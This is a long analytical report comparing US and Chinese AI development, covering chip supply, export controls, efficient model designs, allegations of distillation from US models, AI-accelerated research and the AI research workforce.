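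The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. The cluster would be large enough. If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, as the Ascend 950 does, the cluster could in theory perform as many operations in about five days as were needed to train Kimi K2 Thinking. The doubts are about how reliably the chips work together.

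Software is a large part of the problem. Programmers have spent many years improving CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. Meituan's model is not among the leading Chinese ones, and Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips for K3. The evidence suggests that Chinese chips can train a large model, but not yet that they can train one of the world's best.

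### Money and electricity

US companies are also spending far more on new capacity. Alibaba has committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, Chan told Congress, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. In October, Fortune reported figures as high as $740 billion for those plans. Not all of this is for AI, but the four companies will on average each spend about ten times as much in a year as Alibaba. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly as much as Alibaba will spend in three years.

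Export controls account for only part of this gap. Chinese labs also have much less money than their US competitors, and Chan names limited capital as a separate constraint. Even if the US lifted all its restrictions, Moonshot couldn't afford a data center like Colossus 2.

China's clearest advantage is electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. OpenAI, which was asking for help with new power plants, told the White House in October 2025 that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. Most of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum on average, but the difference is still very large. In the United States, data centre developers often wait years for a connection to the grid.

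For now, China has more electricity than it can use for AI. Horinger runs about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly half as many as OpenAI's data centres. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would together need less than 2 gigawatts, under half a percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Cheap, plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips easier to tolerate, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. It will become a bigger advantage if China starts making enough chips while US companies run short of power.

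### Do the controls slow China down or help its chipmakers?

There is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese labs. Lin said compute was their biggest disadvantage, Moonshot turned away paying customers, and Asian data centres began looking for new customers as soon as the November rule took effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Huawei's figures support this, since three million H200s have more than three times the processing power of everything Huawei will make this year. They would also more than double the stock China had at the end of 2025.

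But Chan argues that the controls pushed Beijing into a national effort to make every part of an advanced chip at home. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023 but has since lost a large part of it to Chinese companies. Labs that once ignored Huawei now help it improve its software. SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term but thinks they may speed up its chip industry later.

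The market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese chipmakers won customers after Washington barred their strongest competitor from selling its best products. Their sales could have grown quickly even if their chips were poor. In 2014, well before the controls on AI chips, Beijing set out to lead the world in semiconductors. When Washington offered to allow H200 sales, Beijing held back imports to protect its own industry. Beijing would probably have supported Huawei without the controls, but they made this support more urgent and gave Huawei guaranteed customers.

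Another problem with the argument is that two kinds of control have different effects. Restrictions on finished chips create demand for Huawei's products, so they may well help the company. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make to meet that demand. As long as the restrictions on memory and machines hold, those on finished chips are unlikely to backfire soon. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could make in 2028, its output would only reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

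The US lead in computing power is at greater risk after 2030. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, although commercial use is probably years away. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips in 2030, which would make up for some of SMIC's disadvantage. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum post, thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 if it masters EUV while US companies run into limits on electricity.

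## How do Chinese labs stay close with less compute, and can it last?

Chinese labs partly make up for their chip shortage with model designs that need less computation and memory. They also learn from US models through published research and, according to US companies and agencies, by training on the models' answers (distillation) without permission. Nobody has measured how much each method contributes. These methods may all help less in future, because US labs can copy the efficient designs, are getting better at blocking distillation, and increasingly use AI to speed up their own research.

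### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few percent of its parameters for each token. Engineers split most of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. In Moonshot's Kimi K2, each token uses 8 of 384 experts, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

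For each token, a layer works in three steps:

1. A component called a router compares the token with every expert and gives each expert a score.
2. The experts with the highest scores process the token, and the others do nothing.
3. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

A router left alone tends to favour a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To counter this, DeepSeek added a small correction to each expert's score in its V3 model. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

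| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

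A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute, though it would probably also have been better. Even when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, all of them still have to fit in memory.

The idea originated outside China. Google's GShard had more than 600 billion parameters and used two experts per token in 2020. Moonshot has also increased the compute it uses per token, since K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for K2.

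### Compressed attention memory

A model generates each token from the text so far, using a process called attention. Recomputing every earlier token at each step would be very slow, so the chip stores numbers called keys and values for each one. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up the chip's fast memory, which is scarce and expensive.

DeepSeek has shrunk the cache in stages. V3 stores one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some of its layers read only the merged entries that look most relevant, while others merge far more tokens together and read all the resulting entries. The model keeps the most recent tokens in more detail.

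According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as the earlier V3.2 and 27% as much computation per new token when processing a million tokens of text, even though it uses more parameters per token.

In V4.1-Flash, layers also share their caches and store each number in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens therefore take up less than 1 gigabyte, compared with about 389 in the first model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the first model's cache would have filled nearly five of them for one user with a million tokens.

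V4.1-Flash also runs most of a user's input through only the first half of its layers, which nearly halves the compute needed to read it. This matters a lot for agents, which read long files and program outputs but often write little.

These savings mainly reduce the compute needed for inference. They can also help with training, because a lab that serves its customers with fewer chips has more left to train with, and because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate huge numbers of attempts.

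### Low-precision arithmetic

Storing numbers in fewer bits takes up less memory and lets them move between chips faster, but it introduces rounding errors. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, which it says nobody had shown to work on such a large model before.

Moonshot rounded the parameters of Kimi K2 Thinking to 4-bit integers (INT4). Rounding this much after training usually damages a model's reasoning, because the model writes very long answers, so Moonshot also rounded the parameters during training. The software computes with the rounded numbers but adjusts a more precise copy, so the model learns parameters that still work after rounding.

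Moonshot rounded only the experts' parameters to 4 bits, and only after pretraining, so its "INT4 training" was less radical than the name may suggest. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that this makes K2 Thinking generate text about twice as fast. A trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each but 500 at 4 bits, so a lab can also run the model on fewer chips.

DeepSeek now uses 4-bit numbers for V4's experts too. It acknowledges that current chips don't do the arithmetic any faster this way, so for now the change mainly saves memory.

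### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The best-known evidence of Chinese efficiency is DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3. The company counted the hours of chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

About 96% of those hours went to pretraining, which took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s (a version of the H100 made for China).

DeepSeek said the $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 GPU hours listed for the later stages of training are very unlikely to include the computing used to create that model. The $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost to repeat the final run using a method already worked out. It understates what DeepSeek spent to develop V3 and is even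 less comparable with a US company's whole AI budget.

The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and gets about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The paper concludes that V3 follows the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its cost.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better but took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many GPU hours as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so V3's mixture-of-experts design could explain nearly all of the difference in GPU hours. Llama's figures may reflect Meta's choices more than the practices of the best US labs, which do not publish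 such details.

In September 2026, three US agencies claimed that DeepSeek was able to understate V3's cost because it had used distillation, which means training on the answers of US models. If it did, somebody else had paid for part of the work behind V3's abilities, and their true cost was higher than DeepSeek reported. But most of the reported hours went on pretraining, where using those answers would have saved much less, so the accusation would not make DeepSeek's figure false.

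### Why efficiency isn't a lasting advantage

Moonshot says its changes since K2 made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability, but its launch post gives no details of how it measured this. If US labs' methods had not improved, a gain of that size would have given a lab with a twentieth of their compute the equivalent of an eighth of their compute. But US labs improve their methods too, and they can read everything DeepSeek and Moonshot publish.

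Anthropic and OpenAI may already be using some of DeepSeek's work. The anonymous blogger insufferable.dev (2026), in *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, points out that Anthropic cut its price for text already in the cache by 60% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI cut its own by 80% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The blogger takes this as proof that both companies copied DeepSeek.

The price cuts are weak evidence that the two labs borrowed DeepSeek's methods. Companies cut prices for many reasons, and both labs may have found similar methods themselves. DeepSeek published the V4.1-Flash design in September, too late to have shaped models that were already on sale that month, but the labs could have borrowed from V4, which came out in the spring.

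Chinese labs had a stronger reason than US labs to save compute. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, says in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese labs found forms of attention that need less compute because they had less of it, while US labs at first just used more. Chinese labs will probably keep finding such savings as long as chips are scarce, but each one gives them only a temporary advantage.

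Efficient small models also have limits, since fewer parameters can store fewer facts. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

### How distillation saves compute

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own successful attempts, which can take a lot of compute when it rarely succeeds. A model that solves a certain kind of programming task once in 500 tries needs about 500,000 attempts to produce 1,000 correct solutions. A stronger model that succeeds half the time needs only about 2,000 attempts, and these run on chips operated by its developer.

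The weaker model can train on those 1,000 solutions until it succeeds, say, one time in five. It can then produce another 1,000 correct solutions by itself in about 5,000 attempts. Distillation removes the most wasteful part of reinforcement learning here, but the model still needs the rest.

A worked solution also contains more information than a grade, because it shows what to do at each step and not only whether something went wrong. This makes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer especially valuable. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects suggests that Google started hiding Gemini's reasoning from users because it feared distillation, and adds that some prominent early research on reasoning models had been built on Gemini.

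Labs also distil their own models. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use, then trained one student model to imitate them all. In this form of distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probability each specialist would have given to every possible next token. Outsiders generally can't do this with a US model, because companies that sell access don't reveal all those probabilities.

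So distillation from a rival gives a lab only part of what the rival's own engineers have. It also works best for skills the rival's model already has, which makes it better for catching up than for taking the lead.

### What US companies and agencies allege

OpenAI told a congressional committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US labs' work, TechInformed reports. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said the labs mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use, and that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

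Anthropic has since made larger accusations:

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | When disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba, one campaign | 151 million | September 2026 |

The June figure comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an online companion to a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. It stresses that these are the company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. The last figure is even less certain because it comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news story. That figure may also overlap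 with the June count.

Anthropic made the September accusations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. This time it named seven Chinese labs, including Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi. It also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of misusing their own users' data, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to its model for distillation").

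Two days earlier, on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting "capabilities worth billions" since 2024, Osmonbekov reports.

Reuters read more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation has spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for small Qwen models.

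These documents are better evidence than the counts in one respect, because the researchers themselves described what they did. But the examples involve small or experimental models, so they don't show how Chinese labs trained their best ones. Reuters also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation but doesn't tell companies to distill American models.

### How the Chinese side has answered

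Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. The foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, while the commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. When US officials complained in private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they could act against intellectual property theft, according to Reuters. They made no firm commitments.

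The companies have mostly kept quiet. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its research. DeepSeek had addressed the subject a year earlier, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model did contain text written by other companies' AI. Its reply covers the accusation about OpenAI and R1, but not Anthropic's later ones.

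Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. The dispute is therefore mainly about permission and deception.

### How much does distillation explain?

An unnamed US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The closest available figure is Anthropic's July estimate that the US lead could have been twice as long without distillation, but the company has not published a calculation that others could check.

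The number of exchanges alone is weak evidence of how much they helped a lab. Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of the text it used to pretrain V4-Pro. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 trillion tokens, a large amount of training material. But a small set of very good solutions can improve a model more than a large set of mediocre ones, and DeepSeek may have used other US models too.

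The timing doesn't settle the question either. SCSP uses Epoch AI's index to show that the gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies say the distillation began in 2024, so it could have contributed to the early convergence, but it evidently didn't stop the gap from growing again. SCSP favours stronger protection for US models, yet it recognises real Chinese engineering gains and says "convergence does not establish causation".

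Anthropic says the labs mostly used distillation to target coding, tool use and long independent tasks. Chinese models have improved quickly at the first two, but long independent tasks are still among their main weaknesses. If distillation could easily transfer a skill, they should have caught up there too.

Outsiders can check much of the other explanation. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published their designs and parameters, and independent formulas roughly reproduce the cost of V3. Brookings concludes that distillation is probably only a partial factor, partly because American AI leaders have recognised the innovations in Chinese labs' papers. That seems right, although distillation could still make a difference of several months to the lag.

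Anthropic and OpenAI have a lot at stake in their accusations because they compete with these companies. If distillation explains Chinese progress, they can also argue that export controls are working. Anthropic argued this in its February post, saying that fast Chinese progress is "incorrectly taken as evidence that export controls are ineffective". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that a US government memo written in response to the dispute is meant to keep access to AI, and the rules of competition, in line with American interests.

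Critics also accuse the US labs of hypocrisy. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies of their books, which Fortune (2026) mentioned in covering the February allegations. These criticisms don't show that the allegations are false. Anthropic is best placed to know whether they are true because it can see who uses Claude and outsiders can't, but it also has a stake in the dispute.

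### The delay of GLM-5.5

If distillation matters a lot, Chinese labs should slow down when US labs get better at preventing it. One partial test is Z.ai, which planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times.

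Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new US rule on overseas computing could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

This is some evidence that Z.ai had been relying on answers from US models, since losing them would hardly affect a lab that didn't need them. But the delay could have other causes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the company's existing model, and training runs of that size often go wrong. Z.ai was also losing access to computing at almost the same time. The account of the safeguards comes from only one anonymous source, who said they were only part of the problem.

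Z.ai kept improving its models and on 23 November released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai will have made up for some of its missing compute and training data with better engineering.

Moonshot's recent record is also evidence against a strong dependence on distillation. When it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, after most of a year of US countermeasures, the model was only about two months behind by one measure. Moonshot may have gathered its training data before the safeguards improved, though, so its next large model will be a better test.

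### Can a lead speed up its own growth?

US labs may have another advantage, which doesn't depend on keeping anyone out. They use their best models to write training code, find faults and design experiments, which may help them build better models sooner.

METR tried to measure the effect at Anthropic, using internal data the company let it access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research.

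The entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng reports METR's estimate as about 1.9 times the old pace and notes that it is quite uncertain. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Qi argues that this changes the competition. In the past, Chinese labs could distill better models from stronger US ones, so US progress helped them catch up. Now US labs are trying to block distillation while using their own models more. A lead in capability could therefore become a lead in research speed, though he acknowledges this is unproven.

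If US labs doubled their pace when Chinese labs were six months behind, and Chinese labs continued at the old pace, the lag would stay at six months for the first six months. During that time, Chinese labs would still be reaching levels that US labs passed before they sped up. After that, the lag would grow by half a month every month, reaching nine months a year after the speed-up and 15 months after two years.

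Automated research would probably help US labs more than Chinese labs, even if both had equally good models. Once AI can write code and propose experiments cheaply, the number of experiments a lab can run depends more on its chips, and US labs have many more of them.

### Will ideas keep spreading?

Chinese labs use AI for research too. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the small programs that make calculations run quickly on a chip. In Moonshot's own test of this skill, K3 performed competitively with Claude Fable 5. Writing kernels is only one part of AI research, but it is useful to a lab that is short of chips.

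It is also unclear whether the speedup in research will sustain itself. In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration would begin soon. OpenAI's most striking chart showed its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, doubling every month, but Denain pointed out that some of them might just have switched from ChatGPT.

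METR's later estimate is better evidence because it measures how fast the models improved rather than how much researchers used AI. But it shows only that one company's progress has sped up. It would show that the process is self-reinforcing only if the pace kept rising as the models improved.

Good ideas still spread through publication. In 2024, for example, US-based researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot showed in early 2025 how to use it on larger models, as Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* reports, then improved it for K2. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

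Moonshot's INT4 method spread in a similar way. Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, built their own version and published it in January 2026 (LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026)).

The leading US labs now publish little about how they train their best models, so publication helps Chinese labs less than these examples suggest. Chinese labs can still learn from academic research, from each other and from what US products can do. DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI showing in 2024 that a model could reason at length before answering.

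US labs don't appear to have pulled away so far. METR's period of faster progress began in October 2025. If Chinese labs had been six months behind then and had kept their old pace, they would have been about nine and a half months behind by November 2026, but estimates from the second half of 2026 were mostly between three and six months. Chinese labs may have sped up as well, through their own use of AI or by learning from others. US labs' best models may also still be private, in which case part of the effect of faster research wouldn't show in public comparisons yet.

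## Which country has the stronger AI workforce?

China now has more leading AI researchers than the United States, judging by who publishes at the field's top conference, and it educates far more of them. But the United States attracts many more people from abroad, and its frontier labs employ engineers who rarely publish. Nobody has counted those engineers, so the US workforce may still be better at building the largest models. A talent shortage doesn't seem to be the main constraint on Chinese labs.

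### Counting conference authors

The best-known counts cover researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a large and selective annual AI conference. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the think tank's count for the 2022 conference. Its staff picked 186 papers at random and looked up where each of the 867 authors had studied and where they worked.

These counts treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, so someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Ohio counts as American. Counting people by where they work can mislead too. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, then co-wrote ResNet, an influential paper on training very deep networks, at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) (roughly, "US media: nearly 60% of top AI talent took first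 degrees in China, and 41% end up working there"), he now has tenure at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. A count taken when he co-wrote ResNet would have put him in China, though he worked for an American company.

MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which traces more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The career histories came from OpenReview, the site where researchers submit their papers and enter their own details, as Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains. The Economist had published its own count in March, based on a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference. Most of the 2019 figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in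 the United States?*

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | 2025 (The Economist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 | Almost 4,000 |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% | 32% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% | 37% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Share of those who work in China | 37% | 57–58% | 69% | 68% |

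The ranges for 2022 are there because later publications give slightly different figures for that year.

MacroPolo reported a 7-point margin of error for its sample of 186 papers. The same method gives a margin of about 4 points for 600 papers, so the five-point Chinese lead in The Economist's sample could be partly due to chance. Ma and Yang's sample is large enough that chance matters little, but it isn't random, because it leaves out authors without a full career history. Still, China leads in both The Economist's sample and Ma and Yang's, which were drawn in different ways, so the lead is probably real.

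### What the counts leave out

University researchers need to publish, but an engineer who keeps 50,000 chips running at OpenAI may never write a paper. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and that Chinese labs' habit of publishing their models may encourage them to publish research too. Leading American researchers increasingly work in labs that keep their methods secret.

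Google was the top institution in the 2022 count, while Peking University and Tsinghua came first and second in the 2025 count. Part of this change may be due to Google publishing less, which could have lowered its rank even if it lost no researchers.

The headline figures also count every accepted author equally. For 2022, MacroPolo separately counted researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, about the top 2%. *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race* (zhangxinyue, 2025) puts only 12% of what seems to be this smaller group in China that year, less than half of China's share of all authors. China's share of the top group may have grown since then, but a lead among all NeurIPS authors doesn't prove it.

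Broader counts of AI researchers vary widely. The data firm Digital Science finds 51,000 active ones in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. About 47% of China's researchers are students, compared with roughly 30% in the West. Another firm, Zeki, counts 220,520 "authors and inventors" in the United States, nearly 16 times Digital Science's figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes Zeki's total and says the United States has more AI talent than any other country. Zeki's data can't support that comparison because they leave out people in China.

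### Who stays and who leaves

The US AI workforce depends much more on foreign-educated people than China's does. In Ma and Yang's sample, 57% of authors took their first degree in China and 69% of those work there, so 39% of all authors did both. Since 41% of all authors work in China, almost everyone in its workforce took their first degree there. The same calculation for the United States gives 12% out of 34%, so about two thirds of the researchers working there took their first degree abroad.

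The Economist estimates that about 35% of authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, the same share as earned one in America. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 38% for 2022.

Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 Chinese-educated researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were at US institutions at the time and checked where they worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Despite years of political tension, the share who stayed was close to the traditional rate of about 90% for Chinese students who take doctorates in the United States.

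The ten who left were unusually influential. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, another founded a different start-up, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

The 2019 group had already settled in the United States, so it tells us little about younger people, who seem to be choosing differently. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. The share who eventually return may be higher, because a count taken today includes doctoral students who are still abroad among those who stayed. China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas* lists 1,480 researchers in its 2025 cohort and 164 in its 2015 one, and notes that many of the recent ones have not yet reached the point of deciding whether to return.

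### Did the flow of researchers to America fall by 89%?

Stanford HAI's report says that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to America than in 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. The underlying data measure net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on a 12-month rolling average.

Net flow can fall sharply while arrivals stay the same, if more people leave. If 1,000 researchers arrive and 675 leave, the country gains 325. If 1,000 arrive and 974 leave, it gains 26, a fall of 92%. The report's figures don't separate arrivals from departures, and its data on talent leave out China, the most important country of origin. The figures are good evidence that America is gaining fewer people than before, but not that arrivals have fallen by 90%.

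Ma and Yang seem to contradict this when they report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025". But their figure compares where people took their first degree with where they work now, so it includes someone who arrived in 1995 and doesn't measure moves made in 2025. About 34% of the 10,280 authors they count work in the United States, and 13% took their first degree there. The difference of 21 percentage points is about 2,160 people, which roughly matches the reported gain. The United States can have many foreign researchers and still be adding to their number very slowly.

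### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people named on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab. They found affiliations for 201 in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. Of these, 111 people, or 55%, had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at a US institution at some point, most of them for just a year.

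The catalogue probably confused some of these people with others of the same name. It listed DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely workplaces for people who build language models. Merging two people's records adds affiliations, so such errors would tend to make the team look more international than it was. The Economist checked only the core contributors to R1 and found that none had a degree from outside China.

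Johnston and Zegart repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, with seven papers and 356 authors. The share who had never left Chinese institutions was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271. Both times, 31 people had worked on every paper. These should be the same 31 people, because anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. Rivals had apparently not broken up the core of the team by DeepSeek's V4 paper in April 2026, though a paper can credit people who have since left.

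Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87% of the people they tracked stayed in the United States. They started with people in America and followed them forward, which is the right way to measure retention. The Hoover researchers conclude that the United States has a retention problem, because most of the DeepSeek authors who spent time there went back to China. But they started with people who had worked for a Chinese company, so naturally most of them live in China.

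### Inside the labs

Labs rarely say how many researchers they employ, but the credits on their models give a rough idea. DeepSeek named 197 authors on its V3 paper, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data and 17 handled business and compliance. OpenAI named 265 on the report for its o1 model. The Economist counted 483 contributors to GPT-5, including marketing and design staff. So the teams behind leading models in both countries number in the hundreds, a tiny fraction of either country's researchers.

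In June, DeepSeek announced plans to at least double the size of every department, according to Liu (2026) in *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*. It advertised 33 types of jobs, including some on a team that builds coding agents to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. One job was open to people from any profession with "extraordinary abilities" who wanted to help create AGI.

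US labs rely heavily on Chinese researchers. According to a leaked list from the summer of 2025, half of the staff of Meta's new superintelligence lab were from China. At OpenAI, 15% of the GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI's leaves out Chinese-born staff who studied only abroad and includes people who did no research.

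Some senior people have left US companies for Chinese ones. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, and ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead research at Seed. Chinese labs also recruit from one another. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model, moved to Xiaomi to lead work on its models. Liang Wenfeng made his investors promise not to poach his staff.

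Pay is part of this competition. *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ma named compensation at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as one of the attractions of working in China. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them. The shares should help retain staff most at companies about to go public, because employees there can hope to sell them soon.

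### Visas, suspicion and travel limits

The US government has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and less comfortable for them to stay. A proclamation from President Trump's first term still bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays, searches of phones and laptops at the border, and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

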